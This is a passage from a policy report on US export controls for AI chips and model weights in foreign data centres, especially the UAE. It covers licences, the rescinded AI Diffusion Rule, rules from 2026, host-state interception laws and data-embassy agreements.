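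Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing. He worried that the deal lacked the right safeguards against Chinese espionage, given China's interests in the UAE. He could not point to a particular weakness because he had not seen the terms, but Microsoft had given outsiders no way to disprove his concern.

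### Licences with unpublished conditions

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under export licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. It described the licences' cybersecurity and national security conditions as strict but did not publish them.

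The same month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department said both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but did not say whether these covered the operator's technicians, repairs or model weights.

The US government has been more open about its conditions for selling certain chips to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), companies that receive those chips must screen their customers so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely. This condition covers only users, so it would not help an American company protect its weights from the people who run the data centre.

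### The AI Diffusion Rule

Smith predicted in 2024 that governments would eventually adopt export rules for the whole industry. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued such a rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first American export control specifically for model weights.

The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that exporting the weights of such a model to any country would have required a licence or an exemption. The control did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, or closed models less powerful than the best downloadable model.

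Under an exemption, companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met baseline security obligations. One of these obligations, according to Shah and Feldman, was to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. BIS would normally have refused a licence for recipients based elsewhere, such as G42.

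The rule also restricted who could run the chips. Companies based in the listed places could apply for a "universal" approval to install AI chips at named sites in most of the world. According to Hogan Lovells, any other company that operated the chips needed a universal approval too. A UAE company could not get one. An American company using its universal approval in Abu Dhabi would therefore have had to run the chips itself or find an operator from a listed place. Of the published American rules described here, this one comes closest to controlling a foreign host's administrative access.

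The rule would still have left gaps, since an approved operator could have employed local technicians and the host state would have kept its power over the site. But it would have limited how much computing power was exposed to these risks. An American company with a universal approval could have placed no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the list.

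On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that officials were not to enforce it before its formal withdrawal. The rule's security obligations for approved data centres were not due to begin until 15 January 2026, so no data centre ever had to meet them.

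### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences with a list of approved organisations for much of the UAE's trade in AI chips. The text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, lets these recipients import advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies
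- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by the April deadline or apply to keep their approval. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. If it means a new headquarters or parent company, American law would bind the operator more directly, but the servers, guards and technicians would remain in Abu Dhabi under UAE law.

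Other companies can apply to join the list. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, along with the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its record of doing so. The rule does not require guards, staff vetting or control of repairs, and it does not mention model weights. The provision closest to site security allows the listed American companies to import equipment such as thermal imaging cameras for their UAE data centres, but does not require them to install cameras.

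The list also prevents BIS from imposing such duties through security conditions on a licence, because an approved company no longer needs a licence for these chips. G42 may have made promises in return for its approval, and some conditions on its earlier licences may still apply, but any such promises or conditions are not public.

Approving government agencies as chip buyers also affects the host state's incentives. A state that can buy chips openly for its armed forces has less reason to seize a foreign company's servers, but it also has more hardware on which to run a stolen model.

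### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's next rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries. BIS dated its announcement 15 November 2026, but most law firms give the 16th, when the bureau filed the text for public inspection. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

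A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is about 0.3 per cent of the computing power planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

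National Law Review (2026) explains that an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites that share their work. The rule also applies after the chips are installed, so a data centre needs permission if it later starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the operator will not provide enough information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

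The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that the chips will be passed on illegally. In these five countries, chips for American companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, the destination, and the type and number of chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the UAE as a destination that needs a licence, with an exception for approved organisations like those in the July rule.

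An American AI company can put its own servers in a rented hall in Malaysia without a licence, as long as its supplier files the required reports. These reports do not cover who guards the hall or repairs the servers.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summary of the rule, describes checks on customers and ownership but no duty to secure a building. National Law Review's part-by-part account mentions no such duty either. BIS decides licence applications case by case, so it could still add security conditions to individual licences.

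The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States again has no export control written specifically for weights, as when Smith spoke to Reuters.

| Document | Status | Limits on who uses the chips | Limits on who touches or runs the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Safeguards unpublished when announced | No training by Chinese firms | "Vault within a vault" considered |
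| UAE chip licences, 2025 | Conditions unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 | Country tiers and caps | Security obligations and approved operators |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | In force | List of approved recipients | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | Licence above 12 million units for companies from embargoed countries | None in the official summary |

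### Why customer checks do little for weights

Controls on chip users and protections for model weights address different threats. The November rule is meant to stop a Chinese company from training its own model on 1,000 rented H100s. A technician who copies an American model uses almost no computing power, so a limit on computing power would not stop the copying.

The customer checks may help a little with the colocation problem that Shah and Feldman describe, because operators will have to learn more about who owns their tenants. But a Chinese company could still rent the next cage for ordinary servers without AI chips, which would get its engineers into the building. The operator gives its findings to its chip supplier, which may have to show them to BIS, but the American tenant may never see them.

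Shah and Feldman note that American regulators could set security standards for data centres at home, covering access, staff screening and incoming hardware. They have fewer tools overseas, but export rules are one of them, because a host that wants American chips has to accept American terms. BIS could make site security one of those terms, as it tried to do in the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A rule on who may enter a server room might face similar objections, though BIS could probably avoid many of them by making site security a condition of exporting the chips.

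### Orders from the host state

Servers are subject to the law of the country they are in, regardless of any contract or export licence. India and Britain, which both have large American-owned data centres, show how extensive a host country's legal powers can be.

Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act 2000 lets the central government or a state government order the interception or decryption of information stored in any computer. The permitted grounds include national security, public order and the investigation of crimes. Whoever is in charge of the computer must provide access and technical help, and can be imprisoned for up to seven years for refusing.

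Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue warrants for "equipment interference", which includes hacking a computer to obtain information. A senior judge must normally approve the warrant first. A telecommunications operator that receives a warrant must take reasonable steps to help and must not disclose it without permission. The Act defines such operators so broadly that many data centre companies would probably qualify.

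Neither law can make an operator hand over a decryption key it does not have, but an order under either could require the operator to let officers reach a running server and attach a device. Both laws restrict the reasons for an order, and neither allows one solely to help a local AI company compete. A model owner could argue this in court, but it may never learn of a secret order.

Operators usually promise in their contracts to tell customers about government demands where the law allows, but this clause fails for the same reason. A model owner can get some protection by keeping the keys and the administrators in another country, so that the local operator has less to hand over, but it cannot move the servers' memory slots out of the host country.

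### What a data embassy promises

A host state can agree in advance not to use these powers. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the best-known agreement of this kind in 2017. It gives the room in Luxembourg that houses Estonia's servers protection similar to an embassy's. It keeps Luxembourg's officials out and protects the equipment and data from search and seizure.

Saudi Arabia has proposed a version that private companies could use, whereas the Estonian model protects a foreign state. The Saudi draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would let the law of a chosen foreign country govern customers' data in some Saudi data centres.

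The main benefit for a model owner would be that local police could no longer enter with an ordinary order. If they entered anyway, they would be breaking an international agreement, and the owner's government could protest as a party to it. The agreement would not make a secret attack easier to detect or stop a bribed technician, and the host state would still control the roads and power lines outside.

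### The same worry in the other direction

Foreign customers have their own reason to distrust this arrangement, because the American companies in it are subject to American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud and communications providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if the data are stored abroad. A bank in Abu Dhabi that pays for local processing may therefore still have its data handed over under an order served in the United States.

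In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's agreement. He added that they had never done so.

Chip makers face similar suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no evidence of them. The November rule is a better-documented concern for foreign buyers, because American officials can now restrict how a data centre uses chips it has already bought and installed.

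Confidential computing does not settle this dispute, because a foreign ministry would still have to trust an American chip maker. A ministry that wants to inspect the hardware for itself will need physical access, which the model owner has good reason to refuse.

### Whether dependence is enough

The best argument for relying on licences is that the host has a lot to lose. G42's approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, which gives the American government regular leverage without having to prove a theft in court. Under the November rule, BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. Those threats concern chips, but the American government could respond in much the same way if it learned that weights had been stolen.

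This leverage works only if someone discovers the theft. It also depends on consistent American policy, but in less than two years BIS issued a control on model weights, declined to enforce it and then removed it.

The unpublished licences may contain good conditions, such as requirements for American administrators, locked enclosures or inspections of every repair. Keeping some details secret is reasonable, because they could help an attacker. But outsiders cannot give credit for conditions they have not seen, and a phrase such as "strict security requirements" could mean anything from a locked front door to sealed servers.

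BIS could publish its security requirements while keeping data centre floor plans confidential. The AI Diffusion Rule set out its security obligations publicly, and companies could criticise them before they took effect. G42's April deadline gives BIS another chance to do this, by stating who may administer the servers, who may open them, and whether the model owner must be told when someone does.
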